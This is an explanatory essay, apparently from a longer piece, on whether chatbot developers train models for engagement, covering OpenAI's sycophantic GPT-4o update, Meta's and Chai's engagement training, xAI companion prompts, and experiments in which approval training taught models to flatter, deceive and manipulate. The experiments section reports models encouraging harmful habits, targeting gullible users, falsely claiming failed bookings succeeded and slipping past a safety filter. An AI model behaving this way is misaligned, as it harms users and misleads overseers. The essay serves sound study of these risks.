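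### Lawsuits and reputation

A chatbot that harms people can be expensive for its maker. One goal of OpenAI's 2025 rules was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm", as part of keeping its "license to operate". Bereaved parents have sued both OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots. A company with a written plan to make users dependent would be in a much worse position in such a case than one that had tried to prevent dependence.

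Lawsuits probably deter dramatic harms better than slight ones. Extra subscriptions bring in money every month, while a lawsuit may take years and requires proof that the chatbot caused the harm. If a chatbot made a million people slightly too confident in their business plans, a court would probably never hear from them. Fear of lawsuits also gives staff a reason to avoid writing down any plan to make models flatter users, even if they don't drop it.

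Concern for its reputation can lead a company to flatter users less, but it can also lead it to keep models they are attached to. Ridicule of the April 2025 update gave OpenAI a reason to reduce flattery. After a larger backlash in August, the company restored access within about a week to the models that some people had grown attached to. A company that learned only from its customers' anger might conclude that it should avoid flattery obvious enough to be ridiculed and never take away a persona that users love.

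### Whether people can leave a bad chatbot

If chatbots are more like computer games than social networks, customers can punish manipulative companies by leaving. People who make this comparison accept that some users would get hooked, perhaps as many as are now ruinously hooked on some other pastime, but they expect the share to shrink. Many players look down on manipulative games, and some countries restrict loot boxes, which are paid random draws.

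On this view, a product can also get heavy use without its developer aiming for it. People open Google Drive often because it is useful. Building a supportive chatbot also seems much easier than building one that makes its users feel worse but still draws new users away from more supportive competitors.

But flattery doesn't make people feel worse, at least at first. Someone who leaves each conversation pleased with a bad plan has no obvious reason to look for another chatbot. Giving up a chatbot can also hurt. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed their companion's personality.

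A company's incentive to cultivate users who are this attached depends more on how it charges them than on how many there are. Altman told reporters that "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships. Even a tenth of one per cent of ChatGPT's current audience would be more than a million people. But with a flat subscription, each of them pays no more than anyone else on the same plan, so a company would be foolish to design its whole product around them. Games can earn a lot from a devoted minority because those players can keep spending. Companion apps that sell gifts and virtual currency can earn money in the same way, so they have more reason to encourage attachment.

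### Where usefulness and revenue come apart

The weakest part of OpenAI's case is its reading of return visits as evidence of usefulness. Suppose an update raises the share of users who come back the next day from 50% to 52%. The increase could come from people like a programmer whose code finally works or a student who now understands calculus, or from people who have stopped calling their friends, and the retention figure would be the same.

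To tell these apart, a company would need to know something about users' lives, such as whether, a month later, they still thought the advice was good. OpenAI said in its August statement that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. That was sensible, but it suggests that its existing measures weren't good enough.

The reasoning about subscriptions doesn't apply to free users funded by adverts. The price of ChatGPT's adverts had fallen to $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents per view. If one message in ten carries an advert, the average message brings in a quarter of a cent, and OpenAI gains from any further message that costs less than that to answer. Idle chatter earns less if advertisers pay by click or purchase, because it leads to few sales. But as computing gets cheaper, more idle chatter becomes profitable.

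Companion apps are an even harder case because they sell the conversation itself. A user who spends less time with a companion may have lost interest, whereas with a tax adviser it probably means their taxes are done. The company might sincerely believe that making the character more lovable makes it more useful. Usefulness and attachment are then nearly the same thing, so users would get little protection even if usefulness does pay better.

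### How flattery could arise without a plan

The by-product view is that flattery and attachment arise from training without any developer intending them. In the text that models learn from, people often write for others who share their opinions, so an enthusiastic post about a diet is likely to draw replies from fellow enthusiasts. A model trained to predict such text will tend to follow an opinion with more of the same opinion, even before raters have scored any of its answers.

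Example answers can reinforce the habit of agreeing with users. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on what it calls "ideal" responses. The writers of these responses are presumably polite, and most of the requests they answer are reasonable. If 950 out of 1,000 requests rest on a sound assumption, a model that always accepts the user's assumption will match the examples 95 per cent of the time. It could learn to spot the other 50, but that takes more skill, and it has few examples to learn from. Training on user approval may then strengthen an existing tendency.

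Claude provides some support for the view that flattery is unintended. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which reports sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Claude behaved this way even though it carries no adverts and Anthropic has told it in writing not to flatter people. The figures don't rule out commercial pressure, because Anthropic sells subscriptions. But Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, and no simple rule can check an answer in either of them, so one would expect an imperfect training method to go wrong there.

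Developers also don't know how to balance what users like against other aims. A model has to challenge users sometimes to be useful as an adviser, but one that challenges everyone is tiresome and often wrong. OpenAI warns against both seeking approval and deciding what people "really" want, and even a charity with no profit motive would have to avoid both. Developers also can't reliably predict what behaviour a given balance will produce. Anthropic says its understanding of how models turn the goals it sets them into specific behaviour is "still developing".

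Developers also work quickly. GPT-4o received five major updates in about its first year, and its developers could have got the balance wrong in any of them. Companies hurry partly for commercial reasons, since one that waits may lose customers to a competitor. But pressure to release a model quickly is different from pressure to make it flattering, and it needs a different remedy, such as longer testing.

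### How much a flattering model reveals

If training often produces flattery by accident, a flattering model says little about its maker's intentions. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer planned for its model to flatter. Suppose also that 95 per cent of developers with such a plan would end up with a noticeably flattering model, and so would 80 per cent of those without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a plan after seeing the flattery is

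(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23.

The flattery has barely changed the probability of a plan. If only 10 per cent of developers without a plan ended up with a flattering model, that probability would be 70 per cent. So the two sides could settle much of their disagreement about intent by finding out how often ordinary training produces flattery. Internal documents could be stronger evidence. If investigators would find a memo setting flattery as a target at 30 per cent of the companies with a plan, and mistake something else for one at 1 per cent of the others, finding such a memo would raise the probability of a plan from 20 per cent to about 88 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but the difference between weak and strong evidence doesn't depend on their exact values.

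Even if a company didn't intend its model to flatter people, it is responsible for choosing to leave the flattery in place once it knows. For example, a company might discover that its model flatters people, learn that a more honest version has lower retention, and decide to delay the fix.

People who hold the by-product view can accept all of this and deny only that the flattery itself is evidence of a plan. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update, despite good user figures, supports their view. But it was an easy case because the flattery was so obvious. A model with milder flattery that nobody complained about would be a better test of what a company does when a fault is good for business.

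The three views lead to different answers on these questions:

1. Do usage figures affect how companies train models and which versions they release, and do the companies use them to find out what helps people or simply what brings them back?
2. How flattering is a model before anyone rewards it for pleasing users, and how much does training on their approval add?
3. Do people come back to a chatbot because it flatters or pressures them, or does that eventually drive them away?
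4. Does a company gain anything from followers that it wouldn't gain from satisfied customers?
5. When a company finds a fault that improves its figures, does it fix the fault?

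## Whether usage figures shape the models people use

Chai Research and Meta have published papers on how they deliberately made chatbots more engaging. OpenAI has explained how users' approval helped make one version of ChatGPT sycophantic, and its employees have told reporters that return visits counted in that version's favour. The evidence about xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, comes from former staff and from instructions that reporters obtained.

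Usage figures affected some of these models more directly than others. The effect is most direct when the figures are part of the score used to decide which answers a model learns to give, or which answer a user sees. It is less direct when staff use the figures only to choose between finished versions. It is less direct still when the figures are a company-wide target, because staff could meet that by improving the app or buying adverts, without changing the model.

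### Chai's reward model

Chai runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In 2023 it wanted to keep more users without paying raters to rank thousands of replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained a reward model on users' behaviour instead.

The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Under one scheme, they labelled a reply as good if the user carried on talking, and under another, if the user did not press the button asking for a different reply. They trained the reward model to predict these labels. When someone wrote to the live chatbot, it generated four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

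Chai did not change the chatbot's weights, so strictly speaking it did not train the chatbot for engagement. But that distinction matters little to users, who saw only the selected replies. Choosing one of four replies at every message also means selecting much more often than choosing one of five models every few months.

In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention after 30 days rose by more than 30 per cent. These are relative increases, so an app that had kept 10 per cent of its new users for a month would now keep 13 per cent. One 30-day experiment compared three versions of the reward model with having none:

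| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12 and 25 per cent is probably real, but the difference between 25 and 30 may not be. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason not to pursue long conversations for their own sake. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it cares more about people coming back than about time spent.

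Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retention, requests for new replies and star ratings. These measures don't show whether the replies were good for anyone, and they would not distinguish a flattering reply from an interesting one. Engagement also depends on things other than what a chatbot says. Conversations became 3 per cent shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay.

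Chai's chatbot was tiny by current standards, and the company's method was simple. The experiment mainly shows that a company can use records of user behaviour to change its chatbot, and that users respond to the change.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has done something similar on a much larger scale. People can create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built 15 successive versions of the model behind them, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. They state their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". After the first public release in July 2024, each version went through roughly the same loop:

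1. Meta sampled conversations with the version people were using, filtered them for privacy and safety, and limited any one character to 3 per cent of the sample.
2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. They also rewrote some of the poor replies.
3. Meta trained reward models on those choices. It trained smaller models to predict what users would do, such as continue within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up.
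4. Several models drafted replies to real prompts, and the highest-scoring drafts became examples for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then pushed the chatbot towards replies that the annotators' reward model scored highly.
5. Candidates that passed the offline and safety checks went into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. The version that Meta released supplied the conversations for the next round.

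Breadth measures how regularly people use the product. Meta calculates the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which each user engaged, then averages those shares across the group. Depth is the group's total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at least once. The paper doesn't specify which unit of engagement depth counts, but it could be messages.

Suppose a group has three users and the test lasts seven days. One user talks to a character every day and sends 70 messages, another talks on two days and sends 10, and the third never opens the app. The breadth is

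(7/7 + 2/7 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.43,

and the depth is 80/2 = 40 messages. If a new model drives away the user who came twice, breadth falls to 0.33 but depth rises to 70, because only the heavy user is left in the average. A rise in depth alone could therefore mean that a model had lost its casual users.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch improved engagement over the previous version. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2 per cent but breadth by only 4.5 per cent, so it mainly increased engagement among people who already used the characters. Some of the gains came from new features rather than changes in how the characters talked. For example, letting the characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7 per cent.

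Version 12 was a failure. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the A/B test, breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 had raised its score on the first reward model, partly by using too many emojis, without becoming more engaging. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything above 65 as a warning.

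That safeguard protects engagement, since it catches models that score well but don't keep people using them. Meta had other safeguards that protect users more directly. Safety classifiers screened characters, prompts and replies, and every version had to pass automated checks and a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave before it could go live.

Nie and colleagues report that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night", and that a model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks learned to favour that sort of language. They compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Their examples are closer to politeness, but the mechanism would work for either. Meta decided not to use its predictions of user behaviour in reinforcement learning, but it still used them to help choose examples for fine-tuning, so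 they continued to influence the model, though more weakly.

It is hard to tell whether the characters became more sycophantic. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. Neither change is necessarily flattery. The main measures Nie and colleagues list do not include how often a character endorses a false claim or a bad plan.

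One of their side experiments suggests that such a trait could grow without being rewarded. The team removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so it could not reward them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If flattery spreads in the same way, a developer could remove every reward for it and still see it increase. That would support the by-product view, even in a project that openly aimed at engagement.

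The seventh version, the last before the launch, was also worse at some practical tasks than the Llama model that Meta started from. It scored 50.5 per cent on a test of difficult mathematics, against 68.0 for the original, and 66.6 against 86.0 on a programming test. People who want to chat with fictional characters may not mind, but making this product's model more engaging was clearly not the same as making it more capable.

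CharacterFlywheel gives the strongest evidence of all the cases that a company trained a model for engagement. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of what was engaging, predicted user behaviour helped select training examples, and engagement was the chief measure of success in the A/B tests. The product is also meant for entertainment, where one would most expect training for engagement.

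### Predicting engagement before a test

Another Meta paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), concerns an assistant that can use tools, which sounds closer to ChatGPT than to a fictional character. A/B tests of this assistant take seven days, and Meta can test only a few of the versions its teams would like to compare. The researchers built a method for predicting a test's result before any user has tried the new version.

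They trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. To assess a candidate, they have it answer a fixed set of 4,832 prompts, score the answers with the classifier, and compare the average score with the current version's. A formula uses the difference and three other facts about the candidate to predict the change in engagement. If the margin of error includes zero, the system makes no prediction.

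For this to work, three things have to line up, which the researchers call alignments:

- **The label and the outcome.** A return within six hours has to be a fair stand-in for engagement over seven days. If people mostly came back quickly to complain about a wrong answer, the classifier would learn the wrong lesson.
- **The classifier and the candidate's behaviour.** The classifier learned from older versions' answers, but it has to respond sensibly to a new version that may write quite differently.
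- **The prompts and the experiment.** Differences between two versions on the fixed prompts have to match the differences that appear when real people use them.

The order matters, because a better formula at the end cannot repair a badly chosen label at the start.

The researchers fixed the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 of them. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of these predictions and found no clear change in the other 17, so none was in the wrong direction. The formula missed 10 of the 68 clear changes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of clear changes that it predicted correctly, was 81.1 per cent. Predictions from the classifier's score alone had an F1 score of 34.3 per cent and were in the wrong direction 31 times.

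Most of that improvement came from accounting for whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable tier of model than the current version. The classifier was badly misleading when the tiers differed. In an earlier batch of experiments, it predicted a rise in all 22 such comparisons, and engagement clearly fell in every one. When both versions came from the same tier, the formula scored 66.7 per cent and the classifier alone 63.0, a difference that could easily be chance. Meta uses the system to choose between snapshots of a model in training and between system prompts. Those comparisons are mostly within a tier, so the 81.1 per cent figure overstates how well the system does its everyday job.

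A mediocre predictor can still strengthen selection considerably, because it lets a team consider many more candidates. In the earlier invented example, the best of five tested candidates was on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for retention. Suppose the team instead uses a predictor to choose from 50 candidates, and that its predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with retention. The winner's expected advantage is

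0.5 × 2.25 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations.

That is almost as much as a perfect test of five would give, before any user is involved. If the team runs an A/B test on the most promising few, the advantage grows further.

Li and colleagues warn that engagement "is not user welfare", that aiming for it can reward needlessly long interactions, and that a return within six hours may have nothing to do with usefulness. They say the predictor should be used only to choose which candidates to test first, and that launch decisions should depend on people and A/B tests. This restricts the predictor's influence, but less effectively if the A/B tests also measure engagement, because a version that helped people and made them return less often could do badly at both stages.

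### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is more relevant to general-purpose chatbots, because the company did not set out to build an entertaining companion. It began tracking usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company to follow how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial. Colleagues used to judging their work by how impressive it was asked why it mattered "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become important measures of success.

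That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, on the reasonable assumption that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and the freshness of the training data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

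Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH seemed off because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

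OpenAI's account is that the company ignored a vague unease, whereas the employees say a team had identified the exact fault. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal launch review. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality", and users soon posted examples of its absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to tone the model down, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

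OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and described the restored version as more balanced. That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

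The company promised to treat faults in a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it used their feedback. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up clicks or looking at return visits, and it probably had no reason to, since both can reveal real faults.

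Users' approval affected GPT-4o directly, through the training reward. According to employees, return visits had a less direct role, as part of the evidence for HH when OpenAI decided to launch it. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained the model on return visits.

### Code Orange and "user signals"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

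A target like this is weak evidence about training on its own. The memo is stronger evidence because Turley attributed at least part of the problem to the model's manner. Staff who read it would naturally have thought about making ChatGPT warmer.

Gizmodo notes that OpenAI also announced around then that it would let ChatGPT have more personality and allow erotica for verified adults. Altman said the company could safely relax its restrictions because it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The timing is also consistent with a commercial motive, but no published document connects the memo to that decision.

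By then, OpenAI also had a reason to be wary of heavy use. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a rise in use is good.

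In December, Altman went further and declared a "code red" after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The company was thus willing to postpone revenue to keep users. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), first published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

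According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal, Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism takes this to mean increasing engagement even if sycophancy also increases. The quote alone doesn't establish that, because better use of the signals could include correcting for their bias towards flattery.

The Journal's article also described how much OpenAI had already relied on such signals. According to a passage quoted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, notes on the article by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their preferences to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way were popular but showed little improvement on internal tests of subjects such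 as science and reasoning.

This is some of the best evidence that approval and capability can diverge in a general-purpose chatbot. But people can reasonably prefer a clearer or better organised answer, which a science test would not measure, so the result does not show how much of GPT-4o's popularity came from flattery. It does show that thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 were only one of the ways users' approval shaped the model.

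### xAI's companions

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found both a measure of engagement at xAI and instructions that seem designed to increase it. Elon Musk spent much of 2025 trying to make Grok more popular, the investigation reports. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

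That summer xAI released Ani, an animated companion with a sexual manner. The Post obtained and verified source code containing Ani's instructions, which were to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions were to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". Another instruction was to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

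Instructions like these are strong evidence of intent, because a person had to write or approve them. The evidence for Grok itself is weaker. Former employees describe a broad push to increase use, including training on sexual conversations, but the Post did not report that "user active seconds" was part of a reward signal. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

### Whether reputation corrected the error

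OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH despite its usage figures can also support the view that companies have good reason to avoid flattery. The company had written in its published rules that sycophancy "erodes trust", and Fortune pointed out that the new personality broke those rules. Critics could therefore hold OpenAI to its own standard. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and started testing for sycophancy. The testing should matter for longer than the rollback did.

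GG is hard to reconcile with this reading. OpenAI released it about a month before HH, without a comparable outcry, and later restored it to fix HH's flattery. If reputation reliably corrected such errors, it should have corrected GG in March. Altman admitted the problem in "the last couple of" updates only after it had become ridiculous in HH.

The public could judge HH because its worst answers were funny and easy to share, but more serious failures happened in private. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show which version each person was using or how much flattery contributed. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so neither the company nor the public could have reacted to most of these cases at the time.

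Reputational pressure therefore seems to have led OpenAI to correct HH quickly, but the milder flattery that came before it only slowly. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default until August, and by October it was treating the new model's failure to connect with users as an urgent problem.

### Other companies

These cases don't support conclusions about the whole industry. They came to light because researchers chose to publish, an update failed in public or employees talked to reporters. A company with nothing to report would look the same from outside as one that keeps quiet. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.ai and Replika as opaque, so Meta's experience with its characters at best suggests what those companies could do.

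Google and Anthropic compete with OpenAI and have the same broad reason to want people to return, but OpenAI's launch decisions are not evidence of theirs. Evidence about one product also doesn't show how a company trains its others. Meta trained its characters for engagement, but the published evidence about its assistant covers only the choice of which versions to test. A company could use return visits to choose a consumer chatbot's personality and ignore them when it trains a model for programmers.

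## Whether training on user approval teaches flattery and manipulation

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so that episode can't show how much the new reward for thumbs-up clicks contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. Researchers have separately trained small models only on approval from simulated users and compared them with the originals. Others have taken models whose training is public and tested them after each stage to see when flattery appears.

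Training a model on user approval can teach it worse behavior than flattery, as the training experiments show. The stage-by-stage tests show that a model can be very sycophantic before preference training begins.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Companies mostly get clicks on single answers, not comparisons between two answers to the same question. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. Each round had four steps:

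1. The current model talked to simulated users, whose situations another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. KTO made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely, and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

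The researchers repeated this in each of four settings until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody told the model to flatter or deceive anyone.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
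| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's views |

One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more cards. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

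The original model had rarely behaved like this, except sometimes when advising on risky choices. KTO can only reinforce replies the model produces, so training must have begun with slightly too permissive replies and built on them. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

Training produced sycophancy in the political setting and manipulation in the booking setting, where the model hid a fact that the user needed. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, because anyone who can't see that a booking has failed may give a thumbs-up to a lie about it.

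Parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and harmful choices don't reliably please users. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

### Singling out 2 per cent of users

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so the researchers changed the therapy setting so that most simulated users preferred good advice. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes in a chatbot's memory, and the exploitable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

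An invented example shows why so few were enough. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement at 9 and good advice at 5, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and good advice at 7. The average ratings are then:

- good advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- encouragement for exploitable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04

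If the model can recognise exploitable users, encouraging them raises average approval however few they are. If it can't, encouragement raises average approval only when exploitable users make up more than 56 per cent of users.

The gain here is only 0.08 points, which a company watching average ratings could easily miss. But the training used only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Out of 1,600 conversations, 32 (2 per cent) would be with exploitable users, and the best-rated sixteenth would be 100. If the exploitable users gave the highest ratings, they would supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples. Something similar could happen at a company if most of the people who click have strong feelings.

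The model also targeted gullible users when it wasn't told who they were. In another version of the experiment, both kinds of user began with identical messages and the model had to work out which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of its conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with other users, so it also mistakenly targeted people who would not have rewarded the behaviour.

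Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't adapt them to one person. Feedback from users is riskier in this respect, because the conversation and the chatbot's memory contain a lot of information about the person giving it.

Released models already respond to information about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), gave 14 models questions containing claims and measured how often they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, which it calls "inappropriate agreement". Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile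 of someone else made little difference.

The study, which used synthetic profiles, shows that a user's profile can make a model less likely to correct that user. It did not examine how the models came to behave this way, so it isn't evidence that training on approval caused the effect.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

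They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and remove harmful conversations before training. They varied its instructions and how strict it was, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had trouble detecting this as harmful. In the therapy setting, it was better at catching overt encouragement of harmful habits, but the model could still learn to encourage them from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

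A stronger filter would probably do better, since GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards. Approval also made up nearly all of the reward in these experiments, whereas a company like OpenAI combines it with signals for accuracy and safety. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what approval teaches when it is a small part of the score.

The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, so they are not a quirk of one Llama model. However, today's leading models are far more capable, and the experiments had no real users. Williams and colleagues cite separate work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real raters about factual and programming answers. That work supports the general mechanism, though in a much less dangerous setting.

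### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a more openly commercial kind of approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, election messages about real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

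El and Zou's summary gives these results:

- a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share, with 22.3 per cent more disinformation
- a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement, with 188.6 per cent more disinformation

Nobody bought anything or voted. A "6.3 per cent increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the original, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The increases in deception are relative to rates that were mostly low to begin with:

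| Fault | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0 per cent relative rise in deceptive marketing is weak evidence, because it amounts to about three extra pitches in a test of 1,024 items. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of the gradings it flagged the same share before and after training.

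The social media result for Qwen is far stronger. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, and all three gradings gave similar figures. But 95 per cent of the trained model's posts were still graded free of disinformation. What was flagged could also be minor, such as changing a death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Llama's posts became more popular with the audience and contained less disinformation, so a model doesn't always have to make things up to win attention.

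Two of the three pairs in the summary also combine results from different models or training methods. For example, the gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The social media pair is the only one with both results from the same trained model.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. Its descriptions therefore appealed to real people as well as simulated customers, but the test did not measure whether people noticed or minded invented details.

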